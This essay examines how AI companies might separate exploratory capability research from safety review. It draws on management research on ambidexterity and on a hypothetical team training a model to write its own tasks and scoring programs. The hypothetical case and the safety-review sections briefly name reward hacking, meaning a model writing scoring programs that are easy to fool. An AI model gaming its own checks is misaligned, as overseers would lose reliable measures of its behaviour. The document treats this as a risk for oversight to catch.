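# Separating exploratory capability research from safety review inside AI companies

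## Exploration, exploitation and safety review

Companies that develop advanced AI models earn money with methods they already understand and spend a good part of it looking for new ones. A training experiment can waste money, but it can also produce a model with unintended abilities, or one that behaves badly before anyone outside the laboratory has heard of it. These companies therefore employ people to judge whether an experiment or a model is safe enough to proceed with. They also have to decide how far to separate the people who explore, the people who run the existing business and the people who review safety, which is a question of organisational design. Management scholars have studied one part of this question, the separation of new from established business, since the 1970s, mostly for its effect on innovation.

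In a hypothetical case, eight researchers at an AI company want to try a new kind of reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it scores well. People normally write the tasks and the scoring programs, but the researchers want the model to write both. If this works, training will no longer have to wait for human-made tasks. It might also teach the model to write scoring programs that are easy to fool, or push it towards skills nobody chose to train, such as breaking into computers. The researchers would run the experiment to find out which of these happens.

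The manager of a team planning an exploratory experiment has two decisions to make. The first is whether the team stays in the department that trains the company's commercial models, under its schedules and its rules for computing time, or moves into a separate unit with different rules. The second is whether the person who reviews the experiment for safety belongs to the team or works for somebody else. These decisions protect different people from different pressures, but they are easy to confuse because both involve separation.

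### Exploration, exploitation and ambidexterity

The terms come from the organisation theorist James March. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) lists search, experimentation, risk taking, play and discovery under exploration, and refinement, production, efficiency and execution under exploitation. Exploration is the search for new capabilities or methods whose results are uncertain, which is what the eight researchers are doing. Exploitation is the refinement and use of what an organisation already knows how to do, such as making a proven training recipe five per cent cheaper, and the term is not a criticism.

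March took a simple version of the problem from theories of rational search. An organisation must choose among several investments, each with an initially unknown probability distribution over returns. It can spend money on an uncertain option to gain information that may improve later returns, or on the option that looks best to improve returns now, but the same money cannot do both. The choice gets harder if new options keep appearing, if the distributions shift, or if they depend on what others choose. These conditions fairly describe AI development.

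An organisation that only explores spends money on experiments but gets little back because it never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits gets stuck with a merely adequate method. March thought exploration was at a disadvantage because its returns are less certain, arrive later and tend to appear far from the people who did the work. Exploitation gives quick and clear feedback: skill at an activity brings rewards, which encourage more of the activity, which increases skill. A company can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one enough of a trial to see its value. This can happen without anyone deciding against exploration, because March found that many of the choices between the two are implicit in incentive systems, in how managers set targets and in the rules for using spare resources.

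Ambidexterity is an organisation's ability to explore and exploit at the same time. Robert Duncan applied the metaphor to organisations in 1976, before March's paper, in a conceptual work on innovation projects. He divided these projects into initiation and implementation. Initiation suits a loose structure with few formal rules, while implementation suits a formal, centralised one, so he advised firms to have "dual structures" and switch between them. O'Reilly and Tushman (2008), in *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability*, read Duncan as describing a sequence, in which a firm changes its structure as an innovation matures. That reading may be slightly too neat, since Hill (2023), in the annotated bibliography *Organizational Ambidexterity*, says Duncan allowed for switching across units as well as within one.

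Twenty years later the emphasis moved to doing both at once. In *Ambidextrous Organizations* (1996), Tushman and O'Reilly wanted managers to fit a firm to its current market without ruining its ability to cope with an upheaval in that market. They called a firm ambidextrous if it could pursue incremental innovation and, at the same time, discontinuous innovation, which breaks with existing technology. Hill recounts that early writers applied the metaphor to various pairs of competing demands, and that most of them settled on March's pair only later.

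### Three forms of ambidexterity

In the structural form, a company places exploration and exploitation in different units, each with its own staff, managers and routines. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes exploratory units that have their own processes and cultures but belong to the existing senior management hierarchy. It classes teams set up outside both the organisation and its hierarchy separately, as "unsupported teams". Structural separation in this sense therefore includes integration mechanisms, which carry information or decisions between the units. The eight researchers would have their own budget and rules, but their head would still answer to the company's executives.

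Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw proposed the contextual form in 2004. In this form, employees judge for themselves how to divide their time, rather than working in separate units. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* gives the example of choosing between serving current accounts to meet a quota and nurturing new customers with slightly different needs. Gibson and Birkinshaw thought this required a work environment that combined stretch, discipline, support and trust. Under this form, the eight would stay where they are and fit the new method around their commercial work. Tushman and O'Reilly have questioned whether the contextual form counts as an ambidextrous organisation, though Hill reports that most of the field now accepts it as a major form.

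The sequential form is closest to O'Reilly and Tushman's reading of Duncan, in which the organisation explores for a period, then reorganises and exploits. *Sailing into the wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) calls this alternation vacillation and compares it with simultaneous ambidexterity in two long-running company cases. It suggests that vacillation may bring higher performance in the long run, with ambidexterity adding a marginal benefit within each long phase, but two cases are thin support for a general rule. O'Reilly and Tushman pointed out in 2008 that the sequential form also depends on markets and technologies changing slowly enough for a firm to finish one phase before it needs the next, and an AI company would have trouble counting on that.

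Some scholars exclude the sequential form from the definition of ambidexterity, while others combine the forms. *Combining Structural and Sequential Ambidexterity* (2023) criticises most studies for treating the structural and sequential forms as mutually exclusive, and looks for organisation designs that join them. No one has settled which form works best. Hill describes a meta-analysis by Fourné and colleagues, covering 113 studies, in which few of the predicted relationships held up. It found some indication that structural ambidexterity suits high-technology industries and contextual ambidexterity suits services. This mildly supports giving the eight researchers their own unit, but has no bearing on who should review them.

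### Safety gates and what a reviewer needs

Safety review assesses whether a model or experiment is safe enough for a company to continue, use internally or release. A safety gate is a decision point that work may not proceed past without approval based on that assessment. Without a gate, the review is only advice, which a team in a hurry can ignore.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document that covers models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI committed to keep using these rules.

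The two levels would affect the eight researchers differently. A gate at release would not affect them for months, and perhaps never if their method only ever trains research models, but a gate during development could stop them halfway through a run. Such a gate may already have a use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. That requirement would apply to the experiment the eight have in mind, provided their model is large enough to count.

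Many safeguards restrict or monitor work without requiring anyone to approve it first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out protections for each stage of a model's life, including sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model. A sandbox limits what a model can reach but does not require anyone to decide whether the experiment should go ahead.

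To decide whether work can proceed, a reviewer needs access to the plans, the logs and the model itself, because a reviewer who sees only what the team chooses to show can judge little beyond the team's presentation. Companies do not always give that access freely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

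The reviewer also needs the skill to judge the work. If only the eight understand how a model might cheat a scoring program that it wrote itself, the reviewer ends up assessing the eight's own account of the danger. Hiring an expert solves part of this problem, but the expert also needs enough time alongside other duties. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, the people who attack AI systems to find their faults, finds that the effectiveness of such testing depends on how organisations allocate resources, distribute tasks and handle competing priorities. Its survey of earlier work also describes companies that adopt AI safety policies without the practices to match, so a company may not apply the safety review its policy requires.

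The reviewer also needs the power to stop the work, or at least a short and reliable route to someone who has it. At OpenAI, the people who do the assessing do not have the final say. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model requires. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

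These needs are in tension. Reviewers find it easiest to see the work and build the skill to judge it when they spend every day with the team, but they find it easiest to say no when the team cannot punish them.

### Two kinds of separation

A company can separate explorers from its main business to protect new work from the demands of existing work, such as release dates, customers and rules written for proven methods. It can also separate reviewers from explorers, to protect judgements about risk from people who badly want a particular answer. Either separation is possible without the other. For example, the eight researchers might move to a separate building with a safety reviewer as a ninth colleague, or they might stay at their desks and send every plan to a reviewer paid by another department.

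An embedded reviewer works inside the team under review. An independent reviewer's pay, budget and manager do not depend on that team. Combining the two decisions gives four possible arrangements.

| | Embedded reviewers | Independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Explorers inside the main organisation** | Hope: the reviewer spots trouble early, and the company's ordinary rules still cover the experiment. Fear: release schedules squeeze out the exploration and the review together. | Hope: someone with nothing to lose can refuse the experiment. Fear: routine smothers the exploration, and the reviewer hears of problems late. |
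| **Explorers in a separate unit** | Hope: the team works boldly, with a reviewer who understands every step. Fear: the reviewer comes to want what the team wants, and nobody outside notices. | Hope: explorers have room to try things, and their enthusiasm cannot sway the reviewer. Fear: the reviewer sees too little to judge, and so approves on trust or refuses by reflex. |

In theory, the separate unit with an embedded reviewer looks the most worrying, partly because of the advice that management research gives to innovation teams. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) draws on earlier work to list what helps such teams: support from top management, permission to break existing rules and a personal stake in the outcome. Dependence on external teams holds them back. But a safety gate is one of the existing rules, and an independent reviewer is an external team on which the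 explorers depend. A personal stake in the outcome also makes a researcher a poor judge of whether to stop. A manager who followed all of this advice could therefore dismantle a safety gate without deciding to.

A company can avoid that outcome by exempting a team from its purchasing rules and quarterly targets while still requiring it to pass safety review. The company has to spell out which rules the exemption covers.

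Real arrangements can also fall between the columns, since "embedded" describes where a reviewer works and "independent" describes whom the reviewer depends on. A reviewer can work among the eight researchers and be paid by someone else. OpenAI's pilot would have combined the two in this way if it had given outside researchers the employee-level access Altman promised. This mixture is attractive because the reviewer sees the work every day without having a career that depends on the result. But even a reviewer who is paid separately may come to share the team's hopes after working alongside it for a year.

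### What carries over from research on ambidexterity

Safety review is neither exploration nor exploitation. The reviewer of the eight researchers is not looking for a new capability, or refining or selling an old one. Review resembles exploitation in that it is a form of control, and O'Reilly and Tushman associate exploitation with control, certainty and the reduction of variance. But a business that exploits controls variance for efficiency, and its customers soon reward it. Safety review slows research, and sometimes ends a whole line of it, to avoid harm that may fall on people outside the company. Some related work is exploratory, such as inventing tests for dangers that nobody has met before, but deciding whether an experiment may proceed is a different activity.

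Studies of ambidexterity measure innovation, profit, growth or survival, so their findings apply to safety only by inference. When O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 2004, 15 used the structural form, and more than 90 per cent of those succeeded. Success meant success as an innovation, so a unit that succeeded by taking a risk nobody had reviewed would also have counted.

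March's account of why exploration is vulnerable fits safety review closely, although he did not apply it there. The benefit of a good refusal is an avoided accident, which is uncertain, distant and nearly invisible to the team that bears the delay. A company that learns from its own feedback will probably underfund review, just as it underfunds exploration, and this is a reason to give reviewers a budget that no product team can take. March also observed that what is good for an organisation is not always good for the larger society. He was explaining why returns are hard to compare, but his remark is close to an argument for having reviewers at all.

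Other parts transfer badly to safety review. In the structural form, O'Reilly and Tushman want the senior team that holds the units together to share an incentive tied to the success of the whole firm rather than any one unit. That is sensible for dividing money between an old business and a new one, but a bonus that rises with the firm's success gives a safety reviewer one more reason to approve an experiment.

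## What separation does for exploratory work

The usual argument for giving explorers their own unit is that people who stay inside an established organisation adopt its beliefs before it learns from theirs. In a 1991 paper, James March used a computer simulation to show precisely how this conformity can leave an organisation knowing less in the long run. Later work on separation builds on his simulation.

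### March's simulation

March's simulation represents reality as 30 questions, each with a right answer that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The 50 people in the organisation each hold a belief of 1, −1 or 0 on every question, where 0 means no opinion. The organisation also has a code, which represents the official beliefs that a real company stores in its procedures, norms and rules. At the start, people's beliefs are random and the code has no opinions. People never observe reality. They learn only from the code, which changes only in response to them.

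Two learning rates govern each round. The socialisation rate, p1, is the chance that a person who disagrees with the code on a question switches to the code's answer. Where the code has no answer, people keep their own. The code's learning rate, p2, affects how readily the code adopts the majority view of the people who currently have more right answers than it does. If that majority agrees with the code on a question, the code's answer stays the same. Otherwise, the code keeps its old answer with probability (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number of people in this better-informed group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. The code therefore changes faster when the group is large and united against it than when the group is divided.

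An organisation with four people and four questions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the right answer to every question is 1, that p2 is 0.5, and that a few rounds have already produced these beliefs:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Ann** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
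| **Cara** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Dev** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ann, Ben and Cara each have more right answers than the code, so their answers can change it and Dev's can't. On question 1 the code already matches their majority, so it doesn't change. On question 2 all three disagree with its wrong answer, so k is 3, and the code keeps that answer with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, and adopts the right one with probability 0.875. The same is true of question 3. On question 4, Ann and Ben are wrong and Cara is right, so k is 2 − 1 = 1, and the code has an even chance of switching from the right answer to the wrong one. On average the code ends the round with 1 + 0.875 + 0.875 + 0.5 = 3.25 right answers, up from 2, though it may have adopted Ann and Ben's mistake on question 4.

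In the same round, people learn from the code. This may lead Dev to drop his wrong answer to question 1, and Ann and Ben to drop theirs to question 4. But conformity does damage on question 2, where the three dissenters are right and the code is wrong. If p1 is 0.9, the chance that all three abandon the right answer in this round is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Usually the code will have been updated to the right answer by then, so people can learn it back. But the code stays wrong with probability 0.125, which leaves a chance of about 9 per cent that the organisation loses the right answer in a single round. Nobody can then rediscover it, because nobody observes reality. If p1 is 0.1, the chance of losing it this way is about one in 8,000.

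March ran the full-sized version 80 times for each setting. Beliefs always converged until everyone agreed with the code, whether or not it was right, and learning then stopped. The organisation ended up knowing the most, by a wide margin, when people conformed slowly and the code learned quickly. Conforming benefits the individual, since the code is consistently closer to reality than the average person's beliefs are. But it later harms everyone, because the code can learn only from people who deviate from it.

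A mixture of fast and slow conformers also did better than a uniform population with the same average rate. Before beliefs converged, the slow conformers contributed more than their share of new knowledge, and the fast ones got more than their share of the benefit. March noted that individuals have no obvious incentive to be slow when others are fast. I think this is the model's best argument for a structural change, since a company that relies on volunteers to hold unofficial beliefs will probably have too few of them.

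When March simulated a changing reality by giving each answer a 2 per cent chance of flipping every round, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance. Giving each person a 10 per cent chance per round of being replaced by a naive recruit prevented this collapse. The recruits helped because they knew different things from the people they replaced, even though they knew less on average. Recruits whose beliefs were already close to the code would have helped much less.

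The model contains no teams, walls or budgets, so it supports a separate exploratory unit only if separation slows conformity and the rest of the organisation still learns from the people in that unit.

### Partly isolated groups

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) separated people into groups of seven. They removed the code and let people learn directly from one another, which let them vary who learned from whom. Their simulated reality had 100 questions. The main text of the working paper gives a total of 280 people, while its appendix gives 1,000. In each round, a person identifies the contacts who are doing better, finds the majority belief among them on each question, and adopts it with probability 0.3. People can tell that a colleague is doing better but not which of the colleague's beliefs is responsible.

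They also made the problem harder than March's by grouping the questions in bundles of five. A person earned five points for answering all five correctly and none otherwise, so someone with four right answers had no sign of being close.

The groups began with almost no contact between them. Fang and her co-authors then rewired each link, with probability β, to a random person elsewhere. Final performance was highest when β was around 0.1, so that roughly one link in ten crossed between groups. With more crossing links, the organisation learned faster but settled on a worse answer, because differences between people disappeared before anyone could combine them. With β at zero, the differences lasted but good ideas rarely spread between groups, and learning was slow and poor. Performance was worse still at the extremes, averaging about 36.7 out of a possible 100 when everyone had a link to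 everyone else and close to zero when the groups had no contact at all.

That last figure depends heavily on the simulation's set-up. A person with random beliefs has a 1 in 243 chance of getting a whole bundle right, so seven people with 20 bundles each start with fewer than one solved bundle between them on average, and a completely isolated group has almost nothing to copy. Real researchers bring working methods with them, so the near-zero result is a poor forecast for a real isolated laboratory. The benefit of moderate contact seems more robust. In the version published in 2010, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, it persisted when the simulation varied the complexity of the problem, the rate of environmental change and staff turnover.

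This model has dozens of equal groups working on the same problem in parallel, so it only loosely fits a company with one exploratory unit beside a large business. The eight researchers from the hypothetical case would be one of the model's groups. The result is a reason for them to keep some contact with the rest of the company, but it is not a basis for deciding how many meetings they should attend.

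### Standard procedures and patents

Simulations show what could happen under stated assumptions. The best evidence that something similar happens in real firms comes from *Process management and technological innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002), a study of how standard procedures affect patents. Process management means mapping how work gets done, removing wasted steps and making everyone follow the improved version. Benner and Tushman expected it to reduce variation in a firm's routines and to favour the selection of incremental innovations over exploratory ones.

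They followed firms in the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999. They measured process management by counting certifications under ISO 9000, a quality standard for which outside auditors check that a firm documents its procedures and follows them. They measured exploration by looking at how much each patent built on knowledge the firm had already used in earlier patents.

In photography, the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm fell significantly as certifications increased, according to an account of the research in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Patents that drew up to nearly 40 per cent on the firm's existing knowledge also became less common relative to those that drew on it for 80 per cent or more. The same pattern was weaker in the paint industry, which had less need of new ideas. Paint makers were mostly cutting costs and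 reducing solvents, while photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology.

Benner explains the pattern much as March does in his account of feedback, but she emphasizes what people can measure. In her example, a firm applies process management to patenting. It may count its patents, see the number go up and conclude that it has improved, even though each patent has become more incremental and less important.

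The study was observational, and firms chose whether to seek certification. A firm under pressure to cut costs might have sought it and cut its bolder research at the same time, without either causing the other. Patents also miss much exploration. Benner and Tushman recommended separating innovative units from process management, but they used the patent data to test whether process management harmed exploration, not whether separation prevented that harm. In *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* (2015), they added the example of 3M, whose chief executive George Buckley blamed the efficiency programme Six Sigma for undermining the company's creativity, but they noted that such stories cannot establish cause.

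Some evidence seems to point the other way. Yiu, Lam and Yeung (2021), in *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness*, found that firms spent more on research and development after ISO 9000 certification. Certified firms also cut that spending more sharply in recessions and raised it more when they had spare resources. Higher spending can still accompany less exploration, since a firm can spend more on research while keeping it closer to what it already knows. But Yiu and colleagues also argued that researchers benefit from reliable routines and well-kept records, which is a fair objection to assuming that every procedure hinders exploration.

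### The 35 breakthrough projects

O'Reilly and Tushman made the most direct comparison of structures. They studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units across nine industries and sorted the projects into four structures.

| Structure | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: inside existing departments and their management | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team: inside the organisation, outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
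| Unsupported team: outside both the organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous: a separate unit that answers to the existing senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The existing businesses' competitive performance also held steady or improved in almost every case under the ambidextrous structure, while it often declined under the others. O'Reilly and Tushman's explanation was that separation protects the new unit from business as usual and the existing one from the distraction of launching something new.

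Their account of Ciba Vision, a maker of contact lenses, shows what the shielding involved. In 1991 its president, Glenn Bradley, launched six breakthrough projects in autonomous units, each with its own research, finance and marketing. The units hired their own staff, chose their own rewards and decided how to move from development to manufacturing. Bradley also cancelled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses to pay for the six. Annual sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion in ten years. Bradley's measures mainly protected the units from competition for money and people, which a change of office alone would not have done.

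The table is weaker evidence than it looks. One category has only four projects. A quarter of seven is not a whole number, so the 25 per cent must be rounded or rest on an unstated way of counting. The standard for success was generous, since a project could qualify through commercial results or through the "application of practical market or technical learning". O'Reilly and Tushman had also been recommending the ambidextrous structure since 1996, and their sample was not random, because they chose companies that were trying to pursue incremental and breakthrough innovation together.

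The larger difficulty is that managers chose the structures. A senior team that believes in a project will probably give it money, good staff and patience as well as a separate unit. Projects that changed structure midway help a little, because each can be compared with its own past. Seven of the eight that moved to the ambidextrous structure improved substantially, and two of the three that moved away from it declined substantially. But managers rarely change only the structure. When Tom Curley, the publisher of *USA Today*, adopted the ambidextrous structure for the newspaper's online service in 2000, he also replaced the head of the service, changed the executives' bonuses and dismissed several senior executives who did not share his strategy.

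*Organizational designs and innovation streams* (Tushman, Smith and colleagues, 2010), an academic article that appears to come from the same project, reports on 13 business units and 22 innovations. It again ranks the ambidextrous structure first. This is some reassurance, but the sample is smaller and several of the researchers are the same, so it is hardly an independent replication.

Two details matter more for an AI company than the headline figure. All four unsupported teams were separate and all four failed, so the comparison supports separation only when it comes with senior backing. O'Reilly and Tushman also reported that functional designs performed as well as ambidextrous ones when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. New AI models often replace their predecessors, and the eight researchers hope to replace the way their company trains its commercial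 models. The evidence for giving them a separate unit may therefore be weakest in their situation.

### Spin-outs and the contextual alternative

Clayton Christensen, who studied how new technologies displace established firms, thought that a unit inside the company was often not separate enough. He argued that companies fund what their existing customers want, and a disruptive technology at first offers those customers little. Managers who deny it funding are acting sensibly by the company's own standards, so he recommended an independent organisation with its own customers.

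The same disagreement arose at *USA Today*. From 1995 Lorraine Cichowski ran the online service on a separate floor, with staff from outside the newspaper and freedom to operate independently. It made a small profit, but it grew slowly, ran short of cash and lost talented people, because the newspaper took most of the capital and her fellow executives saw her unit as a competitor. Cichowski wanted to spin the service out. Curley concluded that it needed closer ties to the newspaper, and he prevailed. O'Reilly and Tushman present the later success as vindicating Curley, but nobody tried spinning the service out. The service had its own culture but depended on the newspaper for money, and either remedy would have addressed that.

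The four unsupported teams also do not settle the argument against Christensen. In Benner and Tushman's 2015 scheme, someone at the parent corporation still manages a spin-out's relationship with the older business, so a team with no support from anyone is a poor proxy for a spin-out.

Benner and Tushman reasonably suggested that a company keep both exploration and exploitation if they create more value together than apart, and otherwise choose a spin-out. By that test, a spin-out would suit few exploratory teams at AI companies. The eight researchers need the company's models, computing clusters and engineers, and if their method works, the company will want it in its next commercial model. A spin-out would need contracts to cover all of this.

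Gibson and Birkinshaw, who proposed the contextual form, disagreed with structural separation. They surveyed people in business units and linked better performance to units where staff could meet current demands and adapt to new ones without separating the two. This challenges the structural view because it suggests that a good working environment can provide some of the benefits expected from separation. However, people in a successful unit may well describe their environment, adaptability and results equally favorably, which weakens the evidence.

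The two camps have since moved closer together. Benner and Tushman suggested in 2015 that the right form depends on timing. Early in a technology's life, experiments are easy to crowd out, and structural separation protects them. Once customers and executives accept the new work as legitimate, a company can shift to the contextual form and let people do both kinds of work in the same unit. On this view, a separate exploratory unit should be temporary, and a manager who sets one up should also decide what would justify closing it. For a new training method, that might be a successful run at commercial scale.

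### How firm is the link to performance?

All of this assumes that exploring and exploiting together is worth the effort. Hundreds of empirical papers have examined the question, and Benner and Tushman cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Paulina Junni and colleagues as evidence that doing both is linked to better organisational outcomes. The link appears with several measures of exploration, exploitation and performance, and other studies have found it in single business units, whole corporations and groups of firms. It seems stronger in uncertain markets, which would include AI.

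A positive link of this kind is weak evidence about separation, because it comes from comparing organisations that explore and exploit with organisations that do less of one or the other, and a firm could do both by any of the three routes. The influence could also run the other way, since a profitable firm can more easily afford research that may come to nothing. The newer meta-analysis by Fourné and colleagues did compare the routes, with mostly disappointing results. The evidence is therefore fairly good that successful firms tend to do both, but much weaker that putting explorers in a separate unit makes a firm successful. Benner and Tushman themselves concluded that structure is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good deal depends on whether the senior team can handle contradictory demands.

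### Would safety review crowd out exploration?

A research manager who had read these studies might conclude that an exploratory unit should be exempt from safety review, because safety review is a formal procedure and formal procedures push innovation towards the familiar.

The opening premise has decent support. The patent study found the effect in two industries over twenty years, and the effect fits both March's account of feedback and what several chief executives came to believe about their own companies. But this is a correlation involving one kind of procedure. The spending data from Yiu and colleagues also show that certified firms did not simply cut back on research.

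It is much less certain that these findings extend from quality procedures to safety review. ISO 9000 governs how people do their daily work, and process management rewards them for doing it with less variation. Safety reviewers can leave the method entirely to the researchers and ask only what might go wrong and how they would contain it. Whether the review resembles ISO 9000 in practice depends on its design. Suppose it relies on a standard set of tests. A team with a proven training recipe can pass with last year's paperwork, while the eight researchers, whose model writes its own scoring programs, must wait several weeks for someone to invent a suitable test. If both teams face the same deadline, the next team to choose a project has a reason to prefer the proven recipe, even though no reviewer has refused anything. Safety review could plausibly crowd out exploration this way, but the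 studies of quality procedures did not test this.

Whether losing variation hurts an organisation depends on its goal, though the argument assumes it always does. March's second model in the same paper shows why. In it, organisations compete on performance, and each result is a random draw from a distribution with some average and some spread. Against a single rival, only the average matters for winning. As the number of rivals grows, the spread matters more, because the winner is likely to have an extraordinary result. An organisation that wants to come first among many should therefore accept more variation, while one that wants to avoid coming last should accept less.

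A company racing to build the best model cares mainly about its best results, while the public that would suffer from a serious accident cares mainly about the worst ones. A reviewer who stops the few experiments with the worst possible outcomes will reduce the variety of research, but that may be the reviewer's job. Someone counting only novel patents or successful launches could not distinguish this reviewer from one who stops everything unfamiliar. To tell them apart, a study would have to record what each team proposed, what the reviewers refused or delayed, and what went wrong in the work they approved.

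None of these studies measured accidents, near misses or the quality of safety review, so the conclusion that explorers should be exempt from review has no evidence behind it. Ciba Vision's autonomous units flourished even though its products included contact lenses and a drug for eye disease, which medical regulators must approve before sale. That is one case, and approval before sale is less disruptive than a review in the middle of a training run, but it shows that exploratory units can prosper without a general exemption.

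March's simulation is more directly useful here as an analogy for the reviewers. A reviewer who sits with the eight researchers and quickly adopts their beliefs has nothing left to teach them, while one who conforms slowly may keep a correct doubt long enough to persuade the company. The analogy fails in an important way, because the code in the simulation learns from people who really are better informed, which the program can determine by counting their right answers. A company choosing between the judgement of the eight researchers and that of a worried reviewer has no such count, and it may find out who was right only by running the experiment.

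## How separated units are kept connected

Once a company has put its exploratory researchers in a separate unit, somebody has to carry their plans, results and worries to everyone else. The idea that this takes more effort the more the units differ is usually traced to Lawrence and Lorsch's *Organization and environment* (1967), which drew on firms in the chemical, food and packaging industries. They used "differentiation" to mean both the formal division into units and the attributes each unit tends to develop to suit its own surroundings. A laboratory and a sales office therefore come to differ in how they think and how far ahead they look.

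The eight researchers would probably drift in the same way. After a year in their own unit, they might call a run "clean" when the training scores rise smoothly, while a safety reviewer would take the word to mean that the model never cheated. A short note that any of the eight could follow would then need explaining to the reviewer. The separation that protects their exploration therefore adds work to safety review, which a manager budgeting for the new unit could easily forget to include.

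However, more contact is not always better. Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational Ambidexterity: Balancing Exploitation and Exploration for Sustained Performance*, treat separation and integration as complements, but warn that integration can destroy the boundary that protects exploratory work. They expect the right balance to vary by task and to need continuing attention from managers. Among their examples, Nespresso remained fully autonomous within Nestlé for more than two decades, whereas a simulation by Nicolaj Siggelkow and Daniel Levinthal supported separating units temporarily and then reintegrating them.

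### The survey of 230 firms

*Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues, 2009) tested which links between units matter. In 2005 the researchers wrote to the executive directors of 4,000 randomly chosen private firms with at least 25 employees, and 452 directors answered questions about how their firms were organised. A year later the researchers asked the same directors about innovation and received 230 usable replies. About half of these firms were manufacturers and a sixth were in construction. They had 520 employees on average, a figure raised by a few very large firms.

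The separation score came from six statements, which the directors rated on a seven-point scale. Three were about separating new work from established work, for example that the firm had "separate units to enhance innovation and flexibility". The other three were about more ordinary divisions of labour, such as separate line and staff departments, so a firm could score fairly high without an exploratory unit.

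Jansen and colleagues measured ambidexterity by adding a firm's score for exploratory innovation, such as selling products completely new to the firm, to its score for exploitative innovation, such as making small adjustments to existing products. A firm that excels at one and neglects the other can therefore get the same total as a firm that is fairly good at both. The researchers found similar results when they multiplied the two scores instead, which penalises imbalance.

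Jansen and colleagues suspected that separation helps firms through four integration mechanisms. Statisticians call this mediation, which means that one thing affects another through a third. For example, a new bridge might raise sales in a town's shops by bringing in visitors. Towns with bridges would then have higher sales, but the difference should shrink if we compare towns with equal numbers of visitors. Jansen and colleagues looked for a similar drop in the benefit of separation when comparing firms that used the four mechanisms equally.

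They first estimated the link between separation and ambidexterity, allowing for the firm's size, age and industry, the size of its senior team and the pace of change in its market. The coefficient was 0.23, meaning that a firm one standard deviation higher on separation tended to score 0.23 standard deviations higher on ambidexterity. When they added the four mechanisms, the coefficient fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

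Part of separation's effect on ambidexterity could pass through a mechanism only if that mechanism was linked to both. For each mechanism, the table gives the two coefficients and then their product, which estimates how much of the effect passed through it.

| Mechanism | What the directors rated | Link with separation | Link with ambidexterity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social integration of the senior team | Whether its members get along, support each other and avoid competing | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
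| Cross-functional interfaces | Job rotation, mixed teams, temporary workgroups, a knowledge network and regular talks about collaboration | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.048 |
| Shared senior-team rewards | Whether executives' variable pay depends on the whole firm's results | 0.30 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.018 |
| Informal connectedness | Whether employees chat in the halls and find people in other departments easy to reach | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.020 |

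Separated firms had significantly more social integration and cross-functional interfaces, and both were significantly linked to ambidexterity. A second method, which estimated all the paths together, identified the same two mechanisms. Shared rewards were more common in separated firms but had no significant link with ambidexterity. Connectedness had the largest coefficient for ambidexterity, but separated firms did not have significantly more of it.

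Jansen and colleagues concluded that social integration "fully mediates" the effect of separation, which is too strong. The four products add up to about 0.12, which matches the fall from 0.23 to 0.11. Nearly half the original link remains after accounting for every mechanism, although 230 firms are too few to reliably distinguish the remainder from zero. The ranking of the mechanisms is also uncertain. Social integration passed and connectedness failed, but their products are 0.030 and 0.020, a difference too small to support much advice.

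Jansen and colleagues found that firms with more separation tended to have more of certain links between units, and that firms with more of those links tended to innovate more in both ways. They also tested whether separation had a larger benefit where the links were stronger, as it would if separation worked only in firms with strong links. They found no significant sign of this, although a sample of this size could miss such an effect, so the result does not show that separation works only in those firms.

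A survey like this cannot show that the links caused the innovation. The directors described separation and the mechanisms in the same questionnaire, so nobody can tell which came first. Asking about innovation a year later helps less than it seems to, because the first questionnaire had not measured it. A firm might have set up separate units and mixed teams because it was already ambidextrous in 2005. A capable senior team could also produce the separation, the mechanisms and the innovation without any of them affecting the others.

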